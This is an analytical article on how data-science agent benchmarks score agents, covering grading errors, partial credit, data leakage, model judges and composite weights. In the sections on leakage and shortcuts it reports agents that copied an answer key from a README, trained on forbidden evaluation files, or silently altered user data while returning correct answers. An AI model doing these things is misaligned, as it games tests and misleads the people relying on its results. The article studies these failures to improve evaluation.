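Errors in those columns tend to occur together. If they were independent, an agent with 84 percent of its columns right would get about 13 percent of 12-column tables completely right, but SWE-Agent's figure was 33 percent. Differences in table length may account for some of this gap, since short tables are easier to complete. Shared causes also contribute, since in four tasks a single mistake affected every column of a table.

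Which agent scores higher depends on whether columns, tables or databases are counted. Under the corrected grading, ReAct got more columns right than SWE-Agent (1,986 against 1,854), both got 66 tables right, and SWE-Agent completed more databases (18 against 15). SWE-Agent's correct tables were concentrated in fewer databases.

There are few later results on ELT-Bench itself. *kRAIG* (2026), which describes a specialized data engineering agent, reports scores of 75 percent on loading and 25 percent on transformation. The scores for this agent and its competitors are all multiples of 12.5 percent, which suggests they were tested on about eight tasks, too few to compare with results on the full benchmark.

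Newer models do much better on a different set of data engineering tasks, Snowflake's data-eng-bench. Snowflake, whose data warehouse ELT-Bench uses, tested the models in its own agent software. Claude Opus 5 passed 73.8 percent of tasks at the first attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 56.6 percent. Snowflake sells that software, but Opus 5 scored only about four points lower in Claude Code.

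### Steps that an agent never reaches

An agent that stops before the modeling step produces no model to grade. The grader can count the missing step as zero or leave it out of the average.

Suppose one agent loads and cleans the shop's data correctly, which is two of the five steps, and then stops. Another attempts all five and gets four right. If the grader counts missing steps as zero, the first agent scores 40 percent and the second 80. If the grader leaves missing steps out, the first agent scores 100 percent because both steps it attempted were correct, so it benefits from skipping the hard ones.

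The two agents in Zanoli and colleagues' test differ in this way. SWE-Agent failed to load the data for four tasks, and in six others it stopped too early and left required tables missing. The corrected benchmark has 2,464 columns, and the two averages rank the agents differently:

| | SWE-Agent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Columns graded | 2,202 | 2,397 |
| Columns correct | 1,854 | 1,986 |
| Correct, missing columns left out | 84.2% | 82.9% |
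| Correct, missing columns counted as zero | 75.2% | 80.6% |

This reversal is uncertain, because another part of the paper implies that SWE-Agent got only 1,728 columns right. If so, it would trail ReAct on both averages. With either count, leaving out the missing columns adds more than eight points to SWE-Agent's score and only about two to ReAct's. ELT-Bench's official transformation score always divides by all 203 tables, so it avoids this problem.

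The available tests suggest that extra time rarely helps agents that run out of it, so counting their missing steps as zero seems fair. In the desktop benchmark DSAgentBench, Rahman and colleagues raised the limit for GPT-4o from 15 actions to 50, and its success rate rose only from 24.5 to 25.8 percent. *AgenticDataBench* reran tasks that had hit a time or step limit, with higher limits, and found no significant improvement, as some agents just spent longer in unproductive loops.

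Scoring unreached steps as zero loses information, since an agent that trains a bad model gets the same score as one that never trains any. A benchmark can preserve this difference by publishing both the share of steps reached and the score on those steps. SWE-Agent reached 89.4 percent of the columns and, by the count in the table, got 84.2 percent of those right. Multiplying the two gives 75.2 percent, the score when unreached columns count as zero.

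### Tracing a failure to a step or a skill

A step score is more useful to a developer if it shows where an error began. *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the end-to-end result, the pipeline's design and the individual sub-tasks. Its conference version contains 104 challenges, with 1,700 files from 24 sources. An agent may have to find the relevant files, clean and combine them, and analyse or model the data.

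The shop's run shows why the three levels can disagree. The agent planned the right steps in the right order, so its pipeline design was sound. It passed most of its sub-tasks when each was given correct input, but its final answer was wrong. An agent that didn't plan to join the tables would also have got the answer wrong, but because of a bad design. The first agent needs to check its data, while the second needs to plan better.

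*AgenticDataBench* uses much finer categories, with 433 skill labels, such as merging tables, that the team drew from solutions on Stack Overflow. Of its 344 tasks, 102 come from the business of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Language models drafted the other 242 for public datasets, and experts revised them. The average task needs 23.5 skills and has a reference solution of 114 lines.

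The researchers tested three models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each in four harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). Some task formats give partial credit, so the task scores are not success rates. The table shows six of the 12 combinations. Its second column counts the agent's actions, such as running a piece of code, rather than the sub-tasks of the request.

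| Harness and model | Successful actions | Runs finished | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeX, Kimi-K2.5 | 59.5% | 99.7% | 48.8% |
| Smolagents, Qwen3.5 | 94.6% | 100% | 47.1% |
| Smolagents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0% | 99.7% | 46.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 99.7% | 46.6% |
| CodeX, Qwen3.5 | 91.1% | 96.8% | 39.9% |
| CodeX, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 88.1% | 31.6% |

The best agent had by far the lowest share of successful actions. It took about 40 actions per task, trying many approaches, reading the errors and revising its code. An action that fails visibly can be harmless if the agent corrects it, unlike the shop's join, which ran successfully but made every later result wrong.

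CodeX with Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped without a solution. If its unfinished runs were counted as zero, its finished runs averaged about 36 percent, still the lowest of the 12.

Averaged over all the agents, with more weight on common skills, scores were lowest for aligning and merging data, creating histograms, and cleaning text. In tasks about social networks, checking the result of a merge was one of the two weakest skills. Agents scored lower on real estate than on any other subject, with no combination exceeding 25 percent, and those tasks require them to align several sources. Agents did better at reading file formats and at general programming, which the paper attributes to the models' training on similar code.

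A language model judges which skills the agent applied badly by comparing its solution with the reference and looking at the task score. This could help with error propagation, because the language model can mark down a bad join without marking down the modeling. But it has to give skill scores that fit the task score. The researchers present the broad agreement between the two as support for their method, although this requirement would produce much of that agreement.

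A low skill score may also reflect the harness. Every language model did poorly at model training in DA-Agent, which stops any single action after one minute. Agents had to use simpler models when training took longer than that, so replacing the language model would not have fixed the problem.

### Partial credit on a real desktop

Rahman and colleagues report both the success rate and the average score with partial credit for DSAgentBench's 275 desktop tasks. In the runs below, the agent received a screenshot and a text description of the items on the screen. The fourth column is an estimate that assumes every successful run scored 1.

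| Model | Success rate | Average score | Average score in failed runs | Success, single-stage tasks | Success, multi-stage tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.7% | 0.76 | 0.45 | 63.9% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.8% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 39.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 35.6% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 32.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.0% | 0.48 | 0.36 | 31.0% | 9.9% |
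| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.41 | 0.35 | 14.5% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 6.6% | 0.39 | 0.35 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6% | 0.36 | 0.33 | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 2.5% | 0.37 | 0.35 | 5.0% | 0.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded about 22 times as often as o4-mini, but its average score was only about twice as high. Even weak agents earned around a third of the points in their failed runs. The grader for numerical tasks, for example, first checks that a script runs and that the output file exists, and gives partial credit for intermediate results. An average of 0.37 therefore does not mean o4-mini was a third of the way to a useful analysis.

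Every model did worse on multi-stage tasks, such as loading, transforming and then plotting data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about a fifth of its success rate, and GPT-4o lost more than half. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, since a less reliable agent loses more with each added step, but multi-stage tasks may be harder in other ways too.

Agents seldom recovered from an error. In a sample of runs that Rahman and colleagues inspected by hand, the recovery rate was 19 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 percent for GPT-5 mini and less than 2 percent for GPT-4o. Some early errors had little to do with data science. An agent might fail to close a pop-up message, or type the characters for a line break into the code instead of starting a new line, which made the script invalid. Misreading or mishandling the screen caused 80 percent of GPT-4o's failures and 33 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.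 Faulty code was the largest cause of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, at 44 percent.

Three people who did the same tasks succeeded 85 percent of the time. The gap between them and current agents is unknown, because neither DSAgentBench nor *AgenticDataBench* covers the models released since. These include Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, their successors Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

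DSAgentBench also lists six agents as open-source, all with success rates below 1 percent. The best two, OpenCUA-72B and Jedi-7B, solved two tasks each. The others were Jedi-3B, UI-TARS-2B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-OWL-7B. Both Jedi agents relied on GPT-4o for planning, so neither was fully open. Jedi-3B solved no tasks but had an average score of 0.31.

These models are designed to control a screen, and for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-OWL-7B, at least 97 percent of failures came from screen control. Their results are therefore poor evidence of how well open models analyse data. In *AgenticDataBench*, where agents work through code and commands, the open model Kimi-K2.5 scored highest of all.

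## When graders accept faulty work or reject correct work

A grader can pass a faulty analysis or fail a correct one. Either mistake changes an agent's scores, usually shifting the success rate and the completion rate by different amounts.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) argues that researchers tend to treat a benchmark's scoring code as the definition of success, although that code can fail like any other software. In the agent benchmark the paper examines, correcting the faulty verdicts lowered the overall success rate from 94.3 to 65.5 percent and changed which group ranked first.

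### Leakage

Suppose the customer file in the shop's prediction task has a column that counts the thank-you vouchers each customer has received, and the shop sends a voucher only after a second order. A model that uses this column predicts repeat orders almost perfectly, but it is useless as a forecast because the customers the shop wants to know about have not placed a second order and so have no vouchers. The agent's mistake is called leakage, which means building a model with information that nobody will have when the model is in use.

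If the hidden test file also has the leaking column, the model does well there too and passes any threshold the benchmark sets. Other leaks affect only some graders. For example, an agent might split its data into training and test rows without removing duplicates, which leaves copies of some test rows in the training data and inflates the agent's own accuracy estimate. A grader that takes the accuracy from the agent's report accepts the inflated figure, but one that scores the predictions on hidden rows does not.

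According to SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an October 2026 study of 220 data science tasks found that most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation. Neither stronger models nor more complex harnesses prevented these failures, and leakage was correlated with higher accuracy. SnipVote is a news digest with AI-written summaries, and its two summaries of the study give neither the share of faulty solutions nor the strength of the correlation.

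*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) estimates how much leakage raises scores by comparing classifiers with and without a deliberate leak. Scores are given as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, in points out of 100. Target encoding replaces a category, such as a region, with the average outcome of the rows in it, and it leaks if that average includes test rows. On average, this leak added 2.42 points. Choosing the input columns using test data added 1.93 points, and duplicate rows added 1.52.

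The effects varied widely around the averages. Leaky target encoding added 9.79 points on one dataset and practically nothing on another, where the clean model was already almost perfect. A gain of two points looks like ordinary progress, so readers can't rely on implausibly high scores to detect leaks.

Rare violations can matter a great deal when someone picks the best of many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examined 312 runs by coding agents. Five broke the rules by adding the labeled evaluation file to their training data, and five others by calculating features from the whole batch of rows they had to score. These ten runs, about 3 percent of the total, included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

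None of the ten runs read the hidden test data. Five trained on the evaluation file, which gave them more data than the rules allowed, from the same year as the test, so their models may really have been better. That would make the comparison between agents unfair but, unlike the voucher column, would not make the models useless.

Searching for a high score may be enough to cause leakage. *LeakBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical prediction, includes a simple program that adds variables one at a time and keeps those that improve its validation score. Both this program and an automated machine-learning tool selected leaking variables. All four local language models in the test also leaked, whether or not the prompt stressed accuracy. The agents that failed the audit had the highest apparent scores.

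Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 41 papers from 30 fields that found data leakage in researchers' work, affecting 648 published studies in total. Automated research systems can make the same mistake. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, used test data during training.

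Benchmark builders can block some leaks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* recommends keeping the evaluation labels behind an interface that returns only a score, so that agents can't train on them. It also suggests scoring the same row in different batches. If the prediction for one customer changes when the other customers in the file change, the model is using those other customers' rows. Neither measure would catch the voucher column, because the shop supplied it and each customer's count is the same in every batch, so finding that leak requires knowing when the shop sends its vouchers.

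*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes checks that make reasonable changes to an analysis and test whether the agent can still tell signal from noise. The checks are designed for users, who find it hard to notice when an agent's conclusion is too optimistic. A benchmark could apply the same idea by giving the agent a dataset with a random outcome. If the agent reports a strong relationship there, its other findings need checking.

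### Right answers without an analysis

A correct answer is evidence of a good analysis only if the agent needed the data to find it. In DSGym, Nie and colleagues tested whether agents needed the data by withholding the files from three benchmarks. If the questions required the files, accuracy should have fallen almost to zero.

| Benchmark | Fall in accuracy without the files | Share of accuracy that remained |
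|---|---|---|
| QRData | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| DiscoveryBench | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| DAEval | 86.8% | 13.2% |

If these falls are relative, an agent that answers 70 percent of QRData's questions with the files would still answer about 42 percent without them. Nie and colleagues suggest that models can answer without the files because they remember the datasets, recognize familiar patterns or rely on general knowledge of the subject.

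The form of the questions probably matters too. QRData includes multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess, whereas DAEval, the question set of InfiAgent-DABench, often requires the agent to report an exact statistic from a particular file.

To remove such questions from their own collection, Nie and colleagues tested five leading models without the files and excluded any question that at least three answered correctly. Questions that only one or two models could answer therefore remain. A newer model trained on more of the source material could also answer some of the remaining questions without the files.

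Another test is to change the data and see whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) does this with single-cell biology questions from the BAISBench benchmark, giving agents data with the relevant evidence removed or reversed. An agent that relies on the data should then give a different answer or say that it can't tell, while one that remembers the published finding will repeat it.

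Only 22 of the 193 questions were suitable for this test, meaning that a reference statistic from the supplied data could determine the answer. The others may still require analysis, but a grader has no simple way to confirm that an agent's answer came from the data.

Agents can also pass a task by copying an answer that the benchmark's builders left in its files. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026), which studied research agents on 100 tasks, describes a run in which the agent copied the answer key from the task's README file and never read the training data. A grader that compares the output with the key would score this the same as a perfect analysis.

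An agent can give an answer without evidence even when it doesn't cheat. An audit in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* checked 2,944 runs for access to answer material or to anything outside the agent's restricted environment, and flagged none.

Shortcuts raise both the success rate and the completion rate, so they can't be detected by comparing the two. They also bring agents' scores closer together. If half the questions on a benchmark can be answered without the data, a poor analyst and a good one may both get that half right, and only the other half can distinguish them.

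### Correct outputs that damage the user's data

Suppose the shop asks for the average value of orders over 50 euros. The agent deletes the smaller orders from the table in memory and reports the correct average. The shop then asks how many orders it received in March. The agent uses the same table, so the number it gives is far too low.

An agent can answer a problem correctly but also change data that the request did not tell it to change, and a grader that looks only at that first answer passes the work. DSEval, whose chains of problems share variables in memory, also checks for such changes. According to the survey by Rahman and colleagues, up to 27 percent of failures on DSEval come from these silent changes, even when the final output is correct.

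That share is large enough to affect a pass rate. If an agent fails 40 problems out of 100 and 27 percent of those failures are unwanted changes to the data, a grader that checks only the outputs would pass about 11 more, raising the pass rate from 60 to about 71 percent. Both rates would be useful, because a damaged table matters to someone working through a long notebook with the agent but not to someone asking a single question.

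Read-only data files, as in DSGym, don't solve the shop's problem, because the agent altered a copy that it had loaded into memory.

### Correct work that fails

*DABstep* (2025), a benchmark of multi-step questions about financial data, uses only questions whose answers a program can check, such as a number or a short list. Its designers accepted that this excludes reports and other open-ended work in return for cheap grading that doesn't depend on a model judge. But even a number can be written in several ways, such as "42" and "forty-two", and a grader that accepts only one will reject correct answers.

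A more tolerant grader can accept wrong answers. Suppose the correct average order value is 40.00 euros, and an agent that fails to remove duplicates gets 41.20. A grader that allows a difference of 5 percent accepts this answer, while one that allows 1 percent rejects it but still accepts 40.10. Requiring an exact match would also reject 40.10, which an agent might get by treating cancelled orders in a different but reasonable way. The right tolerance depends on how far each likely mistake moves the answer, so a benchmark's builders have to work it out separately for each question.

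Questions with several correct answers pose a similar problem. BAISBench gives full credit when the agent's answers match the key exactly and half credit when the agent names only some of the correct answers and nothing else. If a question has three correct answers, an agent that names one of them gets half credit, while an agent that names all three and adds a defensible fourth gets none.

The reference answer can also be wrong. Of the 22 BAISBench questions that a statistic could settle, four (18 percent) had an answer key that the original data did not support. An agent that analysed the data perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on those four, and an agent could match the key on all 22 only by guessing the faulty answers or knowing them beforehand. The sample is small, and the error rate for the other 171 questions could be higher or lower.

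Nie and colleagues checked existing benchmarks by hand and found several kinds of error. Some DAEval questions had no reference answer, and others had an answer that did not fit the question. Some rounding instructions did not match the reference value, so an agent that followed them would fail. Some multiple-choice questions in QRData had duplicate or ambiguous options.

Zanoli and colleagues measured how much such errors cost an agent. Their audit of ELT-Bench produced 660 reports on columns that the grader had marked wrong. Subtracting the 442 columns with mistakes by the agent leaves 218, or about a third, that failed because of the benchmark. The benchmark's errors were of three kinds:

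- The grading script rejected a correct column because it was too rigid.
- The task described a column so vaguely that several versions were reasonable.
- The reference values were wrong.

To identify wrong reference values, an AI agent tried different interpretations of each column's description and wrote a query for each interpretation. For 30 columns, none of the queries reproduced the reference values. A data engineer reviewed all 660 reports and never had to correct the main diagnosis.

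This audit covered only columns that had failed, so it could find correct work that the grader had rejected but not faulty work that the grader had accepted. The rise in SWE-Agent's transformation score from 22.7 to 32.5 percent may therefore overstate the net effect of the benchmark's errors.

Correcting a benchmark's reference answers can raise or lower scores. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports results for 16 agents that translate questions into database queries, before and after experts corrected part of the BIRD benchmark. The changes in accuracy ranged from a relative loss of 7 percent to a relative gain of 31 percent. The losses suggest that some wrong queries had counted as correct under the original answers. Agents moved five places in the ranking on average, and some moved nine.

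*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculates published scores on five benchmarks, including DABstep, after removing tasks that an automatic audit flagged as faulty. Removing only the tasks with major flaws changed the scores enough to matter for rankings. Tasks with minor flaws also accounted for a noticeable part of the scores. The paper recommends publishing corrected scores next to the original ones.

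### How a small grading error affects each rate

Suppose every task has five checks, and the grader wrongly fails 5 percent of correct outputs at random. An agent that does everything right then passes 95 percent of the checks, so its completion rate is 5 points too low. But it succeeds on a task only if it passes all five checks, which happens 77 percent of the time (0.95^5), so its success rate is 23 points too low.

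An imperfect agent's scores fall in the same way. If its true completion rate is 90 percent and its true success rate is 70 percent, its published rates will be 85.5 and 54 percent.

The damage to the success rate grows with the number of checks:

| Checks per task | Completion rate of a flawless agent | Success rate of a flawless agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
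| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 12 | 95% | 54% |

DataSciBench has only 2.3 checks per task on average, so this error rate would lower a flawless agent's success rate by about 11 percentage points. On ELT-Bench, where tables have about 12 columns, the drop would be about 46 points.

A reader could easily mistake the grader's errors for the agent's. With five checks per task, 95 percent completion and 77 percent success, an unsuccessful task has an average of 1.1 failed steps. The agent appears to miss about one step in each unsuccessful task, but in this example it did every step correctly and the grader wrongly rejected some of them.

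Grading errors are often systematic. A check with a wrong reference value fails every correct run, so repeating the task doesn't average the error out. The effect on the success rate also depends on how the faulty checks are spread across tasks. In a benchmark of 100 tasks with five checks each, suppose 25 checks, or 5 percent, are faulty in this way. A flawless agent's completion rate is 95 percent wherever they are, but it succeeds on 75 percent of the tasks if they are in 25 different tasks and 95 percent if they are all in the same five.

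In ELT-Bench, only 30 of the 2,494 columns, or 1.2 percent, had wrong reference values. But if each was in a different table, they made 30 of the 203 tables, or 15 percent, impossible to pass.

Random errors in the agent's favor have a smaller effect. If the grader instead passes 5 percent of faulty outputs, the agent with 90 percent completion and 70 percent success gains half a point of completion. It gains at most 1.5 points of success, because a faulty run counts as a success only if the grader misses every fault in it. Systematic leniency can have a larger effect. DataSciBench's check on the wine data, for example, passes a file full of wrong numbers every time.

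Grading errors can also reverse a ranking when tasks differ in length. Suppose half the tasks are short, with one check each, and half are long, with ten, and the grader again fails 5 percent of correct outputs at random at each check. The first agent truly succeeds on 90 percent of the short tasks and 50 percent of the long ones, or 70 percent overall. The second succeeds on 66 percent of the short tasks and 78 percent of the long ones, or 72 percent overall. After grading, the first scores 58 percent and the second 55 percent. The second agent falls behind because more of its successes are on long tasks, where the grader has more chances to fail correct work.

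### A model judge for charts

Fixed checks work poorly for charts and written reports, so several benchmarks use a model to judge them. In DataSciBench, a vision-language model compares the agent's chart with a reference chart and grades it on a five-point scale. The average grade is part of the benchmark's composite score.

The rubric gives marks for matching the reference's layout as well as its data. The shop asked for a bar chart without specifying its direction, so horizontal bars showing the correct averages would meet the request. But if the reference has vertical bars, an agent that draws this chart can lose marks, while an agent that plots the wrong averages in the expected layout can keep some.

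Zhang and colleagues publish the judge's average mark for each model. The table compares that mark with the share of checks in which the requested chart existed.

| Model | Requested chart exists | Judge's average mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 3.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.2% | 3.05 |
| o1-mini | 30.9% | 2.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.9% | 2.14 |
| GLM-4.5-Flash | 43.6% | 1.13 |
| GLM-4.6 | 66.0% | 0.88 |

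The judge probably did not score missing charts as zero for the older models. If it had, o1-mini could have averaged at most 1.55, which is 30.9 percent of the maximum of 5. Its actual average of 2.87 suggests that the judge graded only the charts that existed, or graded a different set of tasks. If it graded only existing charts, an agent could raise its average by skipping difficult charts.

GLM-4.6's average of 0.88 is hard to explain, because the model produced the requested chart more often than GPT-4o-mini but received less than a third of GPT-4o-mini's average mark. An average below 1 must include some zeros. If the zeros were for missing charts, the charts GLM-4.6 did produce would average about 1.3, which is still very low. Those charts may have been poor. But GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.5-Flash are the two models whose success and completion rates suggest a different way of counting, so the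 judge may have graded them under different conditions too.

Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with human raters and reported a cosine similarity of 0.99. Cosine similarity is 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other, and it is almost always close to 1 for lists of positive marks in a narrow range.

Suppose people give five aspects of a set of charts average marks of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2. The judge gives the same five marks in reverse order, so that it rates highest what people rate lowest. The cosine similarity is:

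(3.4 × 4.2 + 3.6 × 4.0 + 3.8 × 3.8 + 4.0 × 3.6 + 4.2 × 3.4) ÷ (3.4² + 3.6² + 3.8² + 4.0² + 4.2²) = 71.8 ÷ 72.6 = 0.99

The correlation between the same two lists is −1, the strongest possible disagreement, so both a good judge and a useless one can have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

The validation also includes a correlation, which is a better measure because it subtracts each list's average mark before comparing the lists. But Zhang and colleagues calculate it from only five points, the averages of five dimensions. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

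Averages also hide disagreements about individual charts. If people give one chart a 5 and another a 1, and the judge gives the first a 1 and the second a 5, both averages are 3. Hu and colleagues' pilot for InfiAgent-DABench was more informative because it compared GPT-4's rating of each answer with the experts' ratings.

### Judges for a whole analysis

*DSAEval* uses judges for all its grading. For each of its 641 problems, which are based on 285 datasets, the agent submits a notebook with its code and a written report. The judges compare these with a reference solution and score whether the method suits the problem (weighted 0.3), whether the code is complete and correct (0.3), and whether the results are sound (0.4).

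Using judges who consider the method avoids some of the problems with a single accepted answer. They may accept a result that differs from the reference if its method is equally valid or better. They can also catch a faulty method behind a plausible number, which would be missed by checking only the final output. The failure analysis attributes 35.3 percent of failures to methodological reasoning.

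The reference solutions come from textbooks and popular Kaggle notebooks. GPT-5 and Grok-4 turned these into questions, reasoning and answers, and human experts then rejected 73.5 percent of the candidates. The benchmark's designers call the remaining answers a "soft" ground truth. The description is fair, because even a highly rated notebook can contain data leakage. A judge that grades against such a notebook might mark down an agent for avoiding the leakage.

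Sixty percent of a DSAEval score is for the agent's method and code, and the rest is for its results. An agent with full marks for method and code but zero for results would score 6.0 out of 10, more than Qwen3-VL-30B (5.3) or Ministral-3-14B (5.2) scored overall. Judges would rarely give such marks, since wrong results usually point to a fault in the method or code, but the score still doesn't measure the share of problems an agent solved. The designers tested whether other weights would change the ranking of the models.

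They also chose their judges more carefully than Zhang and colleagues did. They compared Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Doubao-Seed-1.8 with human raters and kept two. None of the three was among the 13 models in the main test, but two of them come from developers whose models were tested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is closely related to the benchmark's top model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a judge gives higher scores to the style of its own model family, leaving the judge itself out of the test does not remove the bias.

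Some differences between models are also too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 scored 7.713 and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 7.699, a gap of 0.014 on a ten-point scale. A slightly stricter reading of a few reports could reverse their order.

A judge that agrees with people on ordinary runs may still miss an answer that ignores the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* tests this directly, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge runs that include some with missing or reversed evidence. The judges receive the question, the answer key and a condensed record of each run. A judge that mainly checks whether the agent's answer matches the key will approve a remembered answer even when the agent's data contradict it.

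## What is lost when sub-task scores are combined into one number

Benchmark builders often add each agent's scores into a composite, because a table with eight scores per agent does not rank the agents. The total depends on how each score is weighted, and agents with similar totals can fail in very different ways. In DataSciBench, GLM-4.6 has the second-highest success rate of 26 models but ranks ninth on the composite.

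### DataSciBench's composite, term by term

Zhang and colleagues calculate the composite score S as:

S = 0.65 × completion rate + 0.05 × success rate + 0.05 × judge's mark + 0.05 × (sum of five sub-task measures)

The table applies this formula to GPT-4o and GLM-4.6.

| Measure | Weight | GPT-4o | Points | GLM-4.6 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 0.65 | 68.44% | 44.49 | 44.46% | 28.90 |
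| Success rate | 0.05 | 66.31% | 3.32 | 66.22% | 3.31 |
| Judge's mark for charts | 0.05 | 3.91 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.88 of 5 | 0.04 |
| Data quality | 0.05 | 75.93% | 3.80 | 59.42% | 2.97 |
| Plot validity | 0.05 | 56.14% | 2.81 | 44.35% | 2.22 |
| Data accuracy | 0.05 | 69.33% | 3.47 | 59.40% | 2.97 |
| Requested chart exists | 0.05 | 71.35% | 3.57 | 66.02% | 3.30 |
| Accuracy of trained models | 0.05 | 57.67% | 2.88 | 44.62% | 2.23 |
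| Composite | | | 64.52 | | 45.94 |

The formula matches the published scores of 64.51 and 45.94, apart from rounding. It also matches the scores of every other model except DeepAnalyze-8B, for which it gives a score 0.11 higher than the published 61.11.

Completion rate accounts for 15.6 points of the 18.6-point gap between the two models, and success rate for almost none. GLM-4.6's rank therefore depends heavily on how the grader counts completed steps, and its completion rate looks inconsistent with its success rate. If every successful run had earned full marks for completion, and the success rate were the share of single runs that passed, GLM-4.6's completion rate would be at least 66.2 percent and its composite score at least 60.1, enough for third place.

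The judge's mark enters the formula on a scale of 0 to 5, while the other components are percentages. GPT-4o's 3.91 adds 0.2 points, but would add 3.9 if it were expressed as a percentage (78.2). Even a perfect mark adds only 0.25 points, less than an agent gains from half a percentage point of completion, so the highest possible composite is 95.25 rather than 100.

Correcting this slip by converting the marks to percentages would raise GPT-4o's score to 68.2 but would not change the ranking of the 26 models. However, a reader who sees a weight of 5 percent for chart quality will assume that charts count about 20 times as much toward the score as they do.

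The composite's weights also vary. In the separate results for the 167 BigCodeBench prompts, which have no judge's marks, the scores fit a weight of 0.70 for completion. GPT-4o's score on these prompts is 81.81, while the main formula would give 77.56. The judge's mark in the overall results comes entirely from the other 55 prompts.

### The case for a high weight on completion

Zhang and colleagues defend the weight of 0.65 by arguing that data science takes many steps, and that if a model fails to complete the core ones, the finer measures and the assessment of the final output lose their meaning.

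It is reasonable to treat points for data quality or existing charts as meaningless without completion, but under a weighted sum, an agent with a low completion rate still gets all of those points. A formula that followed this premise would withhold them when completion is too low. A large weight on completion only makes them smaller in comparison.

In a sum, the weights also determine how much of one score makes up for a loss in another. Here, an agent that loses 13 percentage points of success can make up for it with one point of completion. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to the indexes that compare countries on things like innovation, points out that people who build such indexes usually think of weights as measures of importance instead.

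The two agents each passed 20 of 25 steps, but one finished no tasks and the other finished four out of five. Their DataSciBench composite scores would differ by only four points if their other scores were equal.

Zhang and colleagues also cite two earlier benchmarks as precedents. The first is Data Interpreter's ML-Benchmark, where completion does have a weight of 50 percent. But Hong and colleagues give the other 50 percent to the predictive score of the trained model:

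comprehensive score = 0.5 × completion rate + 0.5 × predictive score

DataSciBench gives the accuracy of trained models a weight of 5 percent, much less than Hong and colleagues' formula does, and the difference is large enough to change results. On the Titanic task, which asks for a model that predicts who survived the shipwreck, the agent XAgent completed 83 percent of the required work but had a predictive score of zero. Hong and colleagues' formula gives it 0.42. If the two measures were weighted 65 to 5, as in DataSciBench, it would get 0.77.

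The ranking of agents can also change. Over all seven tasks, AutoGen has a comprehensive score of 0.86 and OpenInterpreter 0.77, because AutoGen's models predict much better. In the proportions 65 to 5, OpenInterpreter would lead by 0.89 to 0.88. Hong and colleagues rely on completion alone for open-ended tasks, such as imitating a web page, but only because those tasks have no common standard of performance.

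The second precedent, DA-Code, does not support the weight at all. Huang and colleagues lead with a score for correct results, although Zhang and colleagues say DA-Code mainly used completion as its core measure. DA-Code's completion rate counts any result an agent delivers, right or wrong.

### How much the weights change the ranking

A better argument for the composite is that the ranking hardly depends on the weights. Zhang and colleagues recalculated it with three other sets:

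- Equal weights for all measures.
- Success-heavy weights, with 50 percent for success, 30 percent for completion and 20 percent for the other six measures together.
- Sub-task-heavy weights, with 25 percent each for success and completion and 50 percent for the other six.

Zhang and colleagues then compared each new ranking with the original using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlations were 0.988, 0.975 and 0.990, and GPT-4o came first every time. They conclude that the results are highly robust.

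For 26 models, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ (26 × (26² − 1))

A rank correlation of 0.97 allows the squared differences in rank to sum to as much as 87. The second-place model could fall to tenth, with the eight models below it each moving up one place, and the correlation would still be 0.975.

The success-heavy weights give a similar result. If the six smaller measures share their 20 percent equally, the squared changes in rank add up to 74, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9747, matching the published figure. GLM-4.6 rises from ninth to fourth in that ranking and GLM-4.5-Flash from 13th to eighth, while o1-mini drops from tenth to 13th.

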